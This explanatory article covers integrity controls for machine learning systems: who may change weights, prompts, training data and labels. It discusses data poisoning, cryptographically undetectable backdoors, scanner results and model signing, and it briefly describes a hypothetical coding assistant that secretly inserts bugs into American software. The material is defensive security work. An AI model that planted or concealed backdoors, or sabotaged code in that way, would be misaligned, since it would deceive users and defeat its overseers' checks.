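# Integrity requirements for machine learning systems: who may change models, prompts, training data and labels

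## What does integrity mean for a machine learning system?

In information security, a system has integrity when only authorised people create or change the information in it, and only in approved ways. An integrity requirement specifies who may create or change a particular asset, who must approve the change, and what record the change must leave.

A machine learning system needs integrity rules for more than its program code, because most of its behaviour comes from other sources. A programmer writes explicit instructions for an ordinary program, but a machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples, in a process called training. It stores the result as weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. An example often carries a label, the answer or rating from which the model learns what its makers want. Language models also take a system prompt, which contains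 standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's input. Anyone who alters the weights, examples, labels or prompt changes what the system does without changing its code.

Security engineers usually group integrity with confidentiality and availability, and call the three the CIA triad. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read sensitive information, and availability means that the system works when its legitimate users need it. *Security and Privacy*, a chapter of the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, defines integrity as restricting the creation and modification of information to those with authorisation. Creation belongs in the definition because somebody who posts a call for violence under another user's name breaks integrity without altering any existing record.

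### An image-sharing site

The chapter's example is a social site like Pinterest or Instagram whose owner wants to keep out violent pictures and calls for violence. The company trains its own image classifier to detect depictions of violence. Software also extracts any text in the image and appends it to a short prompt, which tells a large language model to answer yes or no to whether the text calls for violence. Confidentiality on this site includes keeping the exact prompt from uploaders, who could otherwise word their messages to get around it. Availability includes keeping the moderation service running during a flood of uploads meant to overwhelm it.

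When somebody uploads a picture, the classifier computes its result from the pixels and the weights, not from a list of forbidden objects that a manager could read and check. Whoever replaces the weights file therefore replaces all the site's criteria for judging pictures. The rest of the software keeps working because the new file takes the same kind of input and returns the same kind of answer.

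A change to the prompt takes effect just as immediately on the text side. If someone adds a sentence telling the language model to treat the word "kill" as harmless, some calls for violence will probably get through from the next upload onwards, without any retraining.

Changes to training data and labels take effect at the next training run. The site regularly retrains its classifier from a database that began with hand-labelled images and a public dataset of violent ones. New images are added automatically, labelled "violent" if several users report them and benign if people share them widely and nobody reports them. An internal moderation team can also edit the database through a labelling interface. Training adjusts the weights so that the classifier's answers match the labels as closely as possible, so a wrong label pushes the weights towards the wrong answer for that image and similar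 ones. A few added data points may be enough to change the classifier's answer for a chosen target. In the chapter's example, three points shift the line between two categories far enough to do this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes the general point in its *Machine learning principles* that whoever creates, processes or labels the data has influence over how the model behaves.

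### Direct and indirect write access

Direct write access is the permission or technical means to alter a stored asset itself. An engineer who copies a new file of weights onto the production server has it, and so does an intruder who has found the server's password.

An ordinary user has no such access, but she can report pictures. If she and some friends report harmless pictures as violent, the pictures enter the database under the wrong label, and the next version of the classifier may start removing others that resemble them. This is indirect write access, the ability to alter a model by supplying content, reports or ratings that it later learns from or reads. The site's own software made the database entry and was authorized to do so, so the entry would look normal in a log of who wrote to the database. The chapter also describes a more targeted version, in which someone wants a particular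 image removed but cannot remove it himself. He uploads a few similar pictures, flags them as violent and waits for the next version of the classifier. Sharing on this site could have the opposite effect, since a group that shares violent pictures without reporting them supplies examples labelled benign.

Access can be direct for one asset and indirect for another. A moderator has direct write access to labels but only indirect access to weights. Someone who contributes to the public dataset of violent images has indirect access to the classifier, even if they have never opened an account on the site.

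The two kinds of access need different rules. The company can revoke an engineer's permission, but it can hardly remove the report button, because according to the chapter a site of this kind needs user reports even though attackers may exploit them. The company can instead limit how much a report counts by setting how many accounts must agree, how old those accounts must be, and whether a staff expert must confirm the label before it is used in training.

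### The terms of control and attack

Authentication establishes who is making a request, for instance by checking a password or fingerprint. Authorisation determines what that account may do. In the chapter's design, the moderation service may flag a post but not delete it. Both mechanisms apply to accounts rather than people, so an attacker with a stolen password is treated as the account's owner.

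In code review, one developer writes a change and another reads it before it takes effect. This is a familiar form of separation of duties, the rule that no one person can both make and approve a sensitive change. Review suits prompts nearly as well as code because people can read both, but a reviewer who opens a file of model weights sees only numbers.

Engineers use hashes to check such files for changes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It changes if any bit of the file changes, so comparing two hashes shows whether two copies are identical. A hash doesn't show who made the file or whether it was any good to begin with. To establish who made it, engineers add a digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key or identity vouched for a given hash.

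Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase or a mark in the corner of a picture. The textbook chapter uses "back door" more loosely, for any poisoning that produces the answer the attacker wants on one particular input.

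Writers disagree about where poisoning belongs in the triad. The chapter classes an attack that only makes the classifier useless as an attack on availability, and one that steers it towards a chosen answer as an attack on integrity. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on threats to the most advanced models, count both as attacks on integrity and call them sabotage and subversion respectively. The disagreement matters little for drafting a requirement, because the same rule about who may change the training data forbids both.

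### Requirements for the site

The chapter gives two integrity requirements for the site: only developers in the right team may change the moderation model in production, and users may not modify the prompts. It recommends writing such rules down because the ones specific to machine learning are less obvious than the rest. A usable rule also needs an approver and a record, which other sources cover in more detail. Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorise a model before release, and an independent check that the model in service matches the approved checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). They also want a log of who approved the model, what tests ran and how the model should behave. The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) recommends version-control software that records the author, time and date of every modification, lets someone review a change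 before it happens, and can restore an older version. The agency's later guidelines for secure AI development include prompts and user feedback among the assets that a company should track and protect, according to Information Age's *NCSC releases guidelines for secure AI development*.

Applied to the image-sharing site, this advice leads to something like the following table.

| Asset | Who may change it | Who approves | What record remains |
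|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | Developers on the moderation-model team, through the training pipeline | A second developer; an independent checker compares the file in service with the approved checkpoint | Hash and signature of the checkpoint, names of approvers, test results, intended behaviour |
| Language model (which one, which version) | The same team | A second developer and a security engineer | Supplier, version, date, test results |
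| Moderation prompt | The same team, never users | A second developer and the head of moderation policy | Full text before and after, author, time, reason |
| Training images | Data engineers; the pipeline, for reported and widely shared images | A second engineer, for every outside dataset | Source, date, hash of each version, filters applied |
| Labels from staff | Moderators, each for one part of the dataset | A second moderator, where two labels differ | Labeller, time, old and new label |
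| Labels from user reports | The pipeline, once several accounts agree | A moderator, for samples and sudden clusters | Reporting accounts, times, name of the moderator |
| The rule that turns reports and shares into labels | Developers on the moderation-model team | A second developer and the head of moderation policy | Old and new rule, author, first training run under the new rule |

The last row is the easiest to forget. The rule may be only a few lines of code, but an engineer who lowers the required number of reports from five to one gives everyone with an account a good deal of indirect write access. The row on staff labels follows the NCSC's advice for companies that cannot vet their labellers, which is to split the dataset so that no single labeller ever has access to all of it.

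Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of the measures they list slow developers down enough to deter companies from adopting them. Keeping the names of reporting accounts helps the site remove bad labels once it has found out who was lying, but *Security and Privacy* notes that detailed provenance records (where data came from and who did what to it) can clash with anonymity. A small photo-sharing site inside one company could reasonably apply only half of the table.

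### Two readings of integrity

A company could meet every requirement in the table and still have a classifier that does harm. Whether that counts as an integrity failure depends on how integrity is defined.

On a procedural reading, a system has integrity if nobody has changed it without authorisation. Several official definitions of *integrity* in the glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, take this form, requiring that nobody has altered the data "in an unauthorized manner". On Banerjee and Aarne's behavioural reading, AI systems should be "free from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise their outputs or behavior". NIST's older, related definition of *system integrity* requires that a system perform its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation, accidental or deliberate.

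The behavioural reading is wider than the other in one respect and narrower in another. It covers people who had permission, because it includes the word "secret", but it leaves out unauthorised changes that could not affect behaviour.

Suppose a developer on the moderation team dislikes animal-welfare campaigners and assembles a batch of labelled training images that will lead the classifier to treat their posts as violent. A colleague skims the batch and approves it. Both were authorised to do this, so the system keeps its integrity if authorisation is the only test. Under the behavioural reading it loses integrity, because the developer hid the purpose of the change and the change altered what the site removes.

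Now suppose the moderators mean no harm but misunderstand a new policy. They openly label photographs of boxing matches as violence, everybody signs off, and the next classifier deletes sports pictures. This change was neither secret nor unauthorised, so it passes on both readings, which seems wrong. *On Five Definitions of Data Integrity* (Sandhu, 1993), a paper on database security, argues for speaking of "improper" rather than "unauthorized" modification. Sandhu saw ample evidence that most integrity problems come from well-meaning authorised people trying to do their jobs. He added that an administrator's mistake in the list of permissions can turn improper changes into authorised ones. If someone at the image-sharing site accidentally gives every contractor the right to edit labels, each edit that follows is authorised in the procedural sense. Sandhu admitted that "improper" has a weakness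 too, since what counts as improper is a policy decision in each setting, with no universal answer.

The broadest definition in his survey comes from Courtney and Ware, who say data has integrity when its quality meets users' expectations. On that view, data can lose integrity even if nobody changes it. For example, labels would lose integrity if the site tightened its policy on violence and nobody relabelled the old images. The comparison with ordinary software covers formal integrity models, which turn some of these ideas into rules that a computer can enforce.

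Some unauthorised changes do no harm. If a developer from the team that runs the login page corrects a misspelt word in the moderation prompt without telling anyone, the model's answers may stay the same, though she has still broken the rule in the table. Similarly, a disk fault might alter a few bits in a file of training images without making the resulting classifier any worse. But someone can only establish that a change was harmless afterwards, by testing. The NCSC points out that accidental corruption need not cause any error message, and can go unnoticed while it degrades a model's performance. Tests can also miss harmful changes. Banerjee and Aarne mention that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor, so a stray word in a prompt might look like a typing error and have no effect until the prompt is used with a model that contains the backdoor.

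This is a good reason to write requirements in procedural terms and to enforce them even against helpful people. A colleague can check from the records on the same day whether a change was approved, but people may take months to find out whether it compromised the model's behaviour, or never find out. One definition in NIST's glossary comes close to what such requirements need, under which people may modify data only in a "specified and authorized manner". Someone who has permission but bypasses the approved process does not meet that condition. The behavioural reading is still useful because it explains what the rules are for and why a clean log is no reason to skip testing. But it needs a baseline, because nobody can say that behaviour has been compromised without some statement of what it should have been. A trained classifier comes with no such specification, so the first row of the table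 includes the intended behaviour.

Some papers define integrity more broadly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) includes the integrity of inputs and outputs as well as the model, so adversarial examples count as attacks on integrity. On the image-sharing site, an adversarial example would be a violent picture with a barely visible pattern of noise that makes the classifier pass it. The uploader has not changed any weights, prompts, labels or training images, so rules about who may change them will not stop him. The company has to make the classifier harder to fool or rely on it less. Another paper, *AI Integrity* (2026), uses the phrase in its title to mean the protection and verifiable consistency of a system's ranking of values, evidence and sources, whatever those values are.

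## How does this differ from protecting ordinary software?

A company can protect a file of weights with the same permissions, logs and approvals that it uses for a program. But the methods for ordinary software fall short when somebody has to examine the finished product and confirm that it is sound. Two formal models of integrity that predate today's machine learning industry help identify the problem because they specify what a secure system has to check.

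### Biba's integrity levels

Kenneth Biba published the older model in 1977. He gave an integrity level to every subject (a user or a running program) and every object (a file or another store of data). A higher level means more confidence that a program will run correctly or that data is accurate. In the notation of UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026), a set of lecture slides, i(s) is the level of subject s and i(o) is the level of object o. The strict version of the model has three rules:

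- s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o).
- s may write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).
- s₁ may execute s₂ only if i(s₂) ≤ i(s₁).

A program may use only sources at least as trustworthy as itself, and may alter only things no more trustworthy than itself. These rules mirror the Bell–LaPadula model of confidentiality, which stops information from flowing from secret files into public ones.

Suppose the image-sharing site puts its production weights at level 3, its moderators' labels at level 2, and web pages that anyone can edit at level 1. It wants to train the next classifier on the labels and on pictures from the web. A training job must run at level 3 to write the production weights, but only a job at level 1 may read the web pages. The strict rules therefore forbid the site from training a production model on web data.

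The low-water-mark version lets a subject read anything, but after subject s reads object o, the level of s becomes min(i(s), i(o)). The write rule is unchanged. A training job that starts at level 3 drops to 2 when it reads the moderators' labels, and to 1 when it reads its first web page. It can then save its weights only to an object at level 1, whether it has read one page or a million.

If information can travel from object o₁ to object oₙ₊₁ through a chain of reads and writes, however long, then their integrity levels satisfy i(oₙ₊₁) ≤ i(o₁). Each subject's level has dropped to or below that of every earlier object in the chain, and a subject can write only to objects at or below its own level. The moderation service's level also drops when it loads the weights, as does that of any program that reads the service's decisions.

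Distrusting a model trained on strangers' pages is reasonable, because very few examples can be enough to change a classifier's answer. But if a rule puts every such model at the lowest integrity level, a company that filtered its data carefully is rated the same as one that did no checking. The UC Davis slides describe the same problem in ordinary systems, where subjects' levels never rise, so soon no subject can access anything at a high level. If the system lowers the objects' levels instead, all the objects end up at the lowest level.

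A third version, the ring policy, keeps each subject's level fixed and lets it read anything. The training job may then read web pages and still write production weights. Ordinary file permissions work in roughly the same way, since they control who writes a file regardless of what the writer has read. The training job carries material from level 1 into an object at level 3, which is a counterexample to the slides' claim that the result about chains of reads and writes still holds under the ring policy.

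Kantarcioglu's older slides, *Integrity Policies*, report no real product that implements Biba's model. The UC Davis slides describe a related scheme for the LOCUS operating system, which rated the credibility of software and required a special command to run anything with a low rating. Some designers of AI agents now use integrity labels at run time to track untrusted text in a prompt.

### Clark and Wilson's procedures

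Biba's model has no explicit procedure for making untrusted data trustworthy. David Clark and David Wilson made one central to their 1987 paper "A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies", which drew on how businesses keep their books.

They began with constraints that the data must satisfy. In a bank, today's balance must equal yesterday's balance plus deposits minus withdrawals. An account that held £1,000 yesterday, then took in £200 and paid out £50, must now hold £1,150. Any other figure means something has gone wrong, whoever caused it.

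Data under such control is called a constrained data item. An unconstrained data item is anything the system has not yet checked, such as a number that a clerk has just typed. Only a transformation procedure, a program certified for the purpose, may change constrained items, and it must take them from one valid state to another. An integrity verification procedure checks that the constraints hold. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and every procedure writes to a log that nobody can edit. Whoever certifies a procedure may never run it, which enforces separation of duties.

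Most of this has an obvious counterpart in a training pipeline, as the table shows.

| Clark and Wilson's term | In a bank | In a training pipeline | Where the mapping fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained data item | Account balance | Approved datasets, labels, prompts, training code, checkpoints | The system can control the files, but nobody can state the constraint that good weights satisfy |
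| Unconstrained data item | Number typed by a clerk | Web pages, user reports, public datasets, downloaded models | There is far too much for people to read |
| Procedure that accepts unchecked input | Program that rejects malformed amounts | Data filter; rule that turns reports into labels | No filter recognises every harmful example |
| Transformation procedure | Program that posts a deposit | Training run; script that releases a model | Nobody can certify that valid data will produce valid weights |
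| Integrity verification procedure | Adding up the accounts | Hash checks, tests of accuracy, scans for backdoors | Each covers part of the question |
| Certifier who may not run the procedure | Auditor | Engineer who approves the pipeline but cannot start a training run | Works in principle, but needs enough staff |

Clark and Wilson's treatment of unchecked input suits machine learning better than Biba's levels do. A trusted person certifies the method for upgrading data and need not vouch for each item. An engineer at the image-sharing site couldn't examine every picture on the web but could approve the filter. But Clark and Wilson require the method to handle every possible input correctly, either rejecting it or turning it into valid data. A bank's program can check that an amount is a positive number below some limit. A filter for training pictures would have to recognise every picture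 that might teach the classifier something harmful, including ordinary-looking pictures with plausible labels.

Verification fails more completely for the weights. The site can check that the file opens, that its hash matches the approved checkpoint, and that the classifier labels, say, 97 per cent of a set of test pictures correctly. A backdoored classifier can pass all these checks. The hash will match if the approved checkpoint already contained the backdoor, and the test pictures are unlikely to include the trigger, because the attacker chose a rare one. If the company defined "valid" as "passes our 5,000 tests", a computer could verify validity perfectly, but an attacker could still add a backdoor that left those 5,000 answers unchanged.

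Integrity rules also leave a gap when a company starts from somebody else's model. According to the UC Davis slides, integrity models deal with preserving trustworthiness, not with whether to trust the initial values. A developer who downloads a backdoored model and follows every rule while adapting it may therefore preserve the backdoor.

### Reading, running, repeating and updating

When a programmer changes the number of reports that a picture needs from five to one, her colleague can see the old line beside the new one in a diff and question the change. Comparing two files of model weights produces a long list of small numbers. Legitimate training may alter nearly all of the weights, so the size of the difference doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the model. *AI Integrity* also notes that security tools can flag a modification to code, while poisoned examples become part of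 what the model has learned and leave no obvious trace in the finished system.

Reviewers may not catch the change earlier, in the data, because the usual rules for software treat data as something that a program processes. Under Lipner's requirements for commercial systems (1982), which Kantarcioglu's slides reproduce, programmers are kept off the production system and get real data only through a special process. The slides add that programmers may get a sanitised version, depending on how sensitive the data is. Testing an accounts program on invented customers instead of real ones doesn't change what the program does, but training a classifier on sanitised pictures produces a different classifier. Its developers need the real data to build it, so programmers can't be kept separate from the data. The weights also fit two of Clark and Wilson's categories, since they are a data item while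 the pipeline is producing them and become part of a procedure once the moderation service uses them to judge posts.

A team that doubts a piece of software can often rebuild it from source code and compare the two files. Training a model is harder to repeat exactly. It usually starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, and when many processors split the arithmetic, small rounding differences can accumulate. Two runs on the same data may therefore produce models with different hashes even without tampering, though developers can remove much of this variation if they accept slower training.

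Finally, many models keep learning after release. Ordinary software also receives updates, but a developer normally has to write each one. The image-sharing site's classifier changes at every retraining, even if nobody touches the code. An approval given in March covers the March checkpoint, not the version trained on April's reports. Unless someone repeats the tests for every new version, the company is trusting the pipeline to preserve what the tests found.

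### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests may not be enough to solve these problems. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors escape every practical test, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for deciding on loans. The model does well when the bank tests its accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the firm has a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, and it can sell this service to applicants.

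The first of their two constructions works for any classifier. The firm adds a small component that treats part of each application as a message and another part as a digital signature. Nearly every application fails the signature check and gets the original model's answer. When the signature is valid, the component gives whatever answer the firm wants. Someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs cannot tell this model from the original in any feasible amount of time. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography already depends on that assumption. Even an inspector who has the weights cannot feasibly find an input on which the two models differ, though he might notice the signature-checking component because the construction is not designed to hide it.

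The second construction hides the backdoor from someone who has the full weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. One member of the class is a network that uses random Fourier features. For an input x, it gives the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The training algorithm learns the numbers wᵢ, but draws the vectors gᵢ at random and never adjusts them. A malicious trainer draws them from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. When she adds her key to an input, each quantity inside the inner brackets moves by about a half, which reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the answer. To detect the pattern, an inspector would have to solve a problem at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers also use to build codes meant to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction,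 under a different hardness assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron.

The malicious trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a mathematical proof that she ran the algorithm correctly would not reveal the tampering unless it also covered how she drew those numbers. The earlier table for the image-sharing site has no row for random numbers, and a company that outsources its training should add one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough. They concede that proving a training run correct takes the trainer considerably more work than carrying it out.

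These results do not show that every large language model could contain a perfectly hidden backdoor. Developers of modern networks start from random weights and then adjust all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the hidden pattern would survive that training. But they proved that anyone can rewrite a network, making it only slightly larger, so that further training by gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights) does not change it. A client's extra training may therefore fail to remove a backdoor.

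Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on what an attacker can hide if he can influence the model only through labels. Every backdoor contains a rule for deciding whether an input is a trigger. Suppose the attacker can convey this rule to the model only by labelling training examples according to it. If the model learns the rule from those examples, a defender who has the weights and equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

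Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models applied the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions reached 85 to 93 per cent. Under the hard rule, which depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, the models and the reconstructions were both about 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing. The attackers' models had partly memorised their training examples but could not apply the rule to new lists.

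The proof assumes that whoever is reconstructing the rule already has examples of triggers, which the owner of a suspect model usually lacks. In one experiment, the defender found examples by searching the backdoored model. This took little extra effort when the trigger combined up to eight pieces of text, but mostly failed at ten. The search also used the attacker's fixed response, which a real defender might not know.

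The two papers give a reason to treat direct write access as more dangerous than indirect access. The known ways of giving a backdoor cryptographic protection require control over the weights or the randomness of training, and a user who can only report pictures as violent controls neither. Kaneko's proof does not cover training inputs that an attacker has optimised to fit a secret key, so outsiders might still be able to protect a backdoor this way, though Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has done so.

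### How well do scanners find real backdoors?

Most attackers will not build their backdoors from lattice problems, and scanners for language models have improved a good deal since 2022. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a scanner that searches for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, the scanner starts the answers to about 20 harmless prompts with that word and lets the model continue. If the word is "Click", a clean model continues differently after a question about national parks than after one about cooking, but a model with a backdoor that advertises a malicious link tends to produce that link after both. The scanner needs the model's next-word probabilities but not its weights.

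On 153 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner gives a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. BAIT also scored 1.00 in one round of TrojAI, a long-running competition in backdoor scanning. Shen and colleagues mainly studied backdoors that produce one fixed response whatever the prompt, the kind BAIT's search suits best.

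*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that searches for the backdoor's trigger instead. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the team found that backdoored models often repeat the poisoned examples when given only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The scanner collects 510 outputs with varied settings, picks out recurring strings, and tries each one in front of ordinary prompts. A true trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and to change it sharply. It also affects the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word affects the processing of the others, so that the rest of the prompt is only weakly connected to the trigger. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because a fragment is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the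 smallest model tested, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the trigger did so about half the time.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors (88 per cent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code when triggered, a backdoor whose response varies. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish the false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on 13.

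The Microsoft method also depends on memorisation, which varies between models. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) saw only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they trained. Their method takes a second model that the defender believes is clean, trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then compares the two models on a wider set. Since the ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, the clean model does not learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models diverge on prompts that come close to triggering it.

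The researchers tested the method on 518 groups of prompts. They ranked the groups by how far the two models diverged, and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top the relevant groups came. With the better of two distance measures in each case, the score was 0.91 for one third-party backdoor (random ordering would give 0.31), 0.78 for a backdoor that responds to obsessive love of Harry Potter (random: 0.18), and only 0.40 for one that responds to the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars (random: 0.17). A general collection of prompts contains far fewer that resemble an arbitrary string than that resemble a topic. The researchers had also added some groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. The method produces a list of suspicious prompts, so somebody still has to read it and decide whether the model is safe to use.

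Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method against an attacker who knew about it and trained the backdoored model to stay close to the clean one. The attacker could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. This is encouraging, but they tested only one way of evading the method.

Results tend to look better when researchers already know part of the answer. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports separating triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, using internal features of models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but the triggers were known in advance. Qin, Hua and colleagues instead already knew the harmful action and searched for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

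A clean scan still makes a backdoor less likely. Suppose one in a hundred downloaded models has a fixed-response backdoor, and a scanner catches 88 per cent of them without false alarms. A model that passes then has about one chance in 800 of having such a backdoor. This estimate holds only if attackers keep using the kind of backdoor the scanner was tested on. *AI Integrity* describes a hypothetical coding assistant that inserts subtle bugs when it recognises American software, at a rate low enough to pass for ordinary mistakes. It has no fixed response for BAIT to find, and the bugs would barely stand out from the model's normal output. A company can use a scan as grounds to reject a model, but not as a substitute for Clark and Wilson's verification procedure.

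### Is compiled software any different?

Ordinary software has arguably never met this standard either. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, made this case in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions that hardly anyone reads. Thompson described a compiler with two secret additions. When it translates the program that checks passwords, it inserts an extra password that always works. When it translates a new version of the compiler itself, it inserts both additions again. The attacker builds this compiler once and then deletes the additions from the source. A reviewer can then read all the source code for both programs and find nothing wrong, even though each new copy of the compiler still carries the attack.

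The other differences also have counterparts in ordinary software. A diff between two versions of a compiled program is not usefully readable. Configuration files and spreadsheet macros are data that act as code. Builds of the same source can differ because the compiler inserts the date. Many programs update themselves overnight. An attacker could also build the signature check from Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction into a login program, and testers who only tried passwords would not find it.

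On all these points the difference is one of degree, although the degree matters. An expert can take a suspicious program apart and follow its instructions one at a time, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for a whole large model. One remedy for Thompson's attack also relies on something a model lacks, which is source code that people can read and that sets out what the program is supposed to do. In David A. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, a tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final file with the suspect one bit by bit. Under the right conditions, a match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source. The tester can then look for faults in the source, where they would be visible even though reviewers sometimes miss them.

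Suppose the image-sharing site did the same and retrained its classifier to an identical file. It would then know that the weights came from the recorded data, code and random numbers. But if the data contained poisoned pictures, retraining would reproduce the backdoor too. The site could inspect the pictures, but none of them shows what the classifier will do, and a poisoned one may look like any other. Thompson's moral was that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves. A company that trains its own classifier on pictures supplied by strangers has not entirely created it.

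## How can anyone tell whether a model's weights were changed?

Anyone can check whether a file of weights is identical to one that somebody vouched for earlier, even though nobody can judge the weights by reading them. For a finished model, this takes a single command. It is much harder while a model is still training, and a check of stored files can't detect changes to the weights after a computer has loaded them.

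Many companies need such a check because they download models from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face or Kaggle where people publish models, instead of training their own. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) observed in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on these sites indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its makers intended in training. Mihai Maruseac, who leads this work at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, gave an example in a 2026 OpenSSF podcast. Several accounts on Hugging Face offer Meta's Llama models. One belongs to Meta, and others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that a familiar name doesn't prove a model is genuine.

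### Signing a model step by step

The foundation's format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), treats a model as a folder of files. Suppose an outside supplier provides the language model that the image-sharing site uses to judge text, and the model's folder holds a configuration file, a tokenizer file (which determines how text is split into tokens) and three large weight files.

The supplier first runs a program that computes a hash of every file. The program's documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, gives SHA-256 as the default method, which produces 256 bits for a file of any size. Hashing is the slowest step because the program has to read the whole model. Hashing 1 GB pieces in parallel can be faster, but it produces more hashes. A copy of Llama 3.1 shown in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* takes up 131 GB, so it would need at least 132 hashes, totaling about 4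 kilobytes.

The program then writes a manifest listing each file's name and hash, and the supplier signs the manifest. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the signature goes into a separate file. The model's own files don't change, so the method works for any model format.

The supplier can sign a model with a private key, but anyone who steals the key can sign malicious models too. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), cites the SolarWinds attack as an example. The paper proposes Sigstore, a free signing service, as an alternative. A developer, or the training program itself, proves its identity through an account with a provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, so there is no long-lived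 key to steal.

Sigstore also records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit. A rogue insider can still release a model as if the company had signed it, but can't hide having done so. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* goes further and says the log prevents such releases. Someone has to check the log, so PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to watch it for unexpected uses of their identity. A supplier who signs with an ordinary key gets no such log entry.

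### One swapped file

Suppose an intruder on the site's storage server replaces the second file of weights with another of the same name and size. The model would still load and answer questions. Before loading the model, the site's verification program checks that the manifest's signature is valid and was made by the expected supplier. It then recomputes every hash from the files on disk and compares them with those in the manifest. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

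| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash computed from disk | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 41c9… | 41c9… | Yes |
| Tokenizer | b07e… | b07e… | Yes |
| Weights, part 1 | 9d35… | 9d35… | Yes |
| Weights, part 2 | e812… | 5fa6… | No |
| Weights, part 3 | 27bb… | 27bb… | Yes |

The program rejects the whole model if it finds a single mismatch. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with a small IBM model. Deleting just the configuration file makes verification fail.

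The intruder might edit the manifest so that it lists 5fa6, but then the supplier's signature would no longer match it. He might sign the edited manifest himself. That signature would be valid, so the site will catch him only if it checks who signed. The verification command therefore requires the expected signer's identity. He could also delete the signature, so the site has to refuse unsigned models.

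An attacker's best option may be to replace the entire folder, including the signature, with an older release from the same supplier that has a known weakness. The files will still match their signature because the supplier did sign that release. The site can prevent this only by also recording the hash of the version it approved and comparing the files against it.

Signing each file separately would make the swap easier. Red Hat notes that users can mix and match individually signed files. The intruder could therefore take part 2 from a different genuine release and pass every check. Signing the list prevents this because the signature then covers the files as a set.

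A manifest protects only the files it lists. By default, Sigstore's program skips files that belong to the version-control tool git, and users can tell it to skip others, such as a README. Skipping a file that nobody executes is harmless, but an engineer who excludes the configuration file leaves unprotected a file that affects how the model runs.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody altered them between the signing and the check. It does not show that the training data was clean or that the model behaves well, so a model that already had a backdoor when the supplier signed it will still pass the check.

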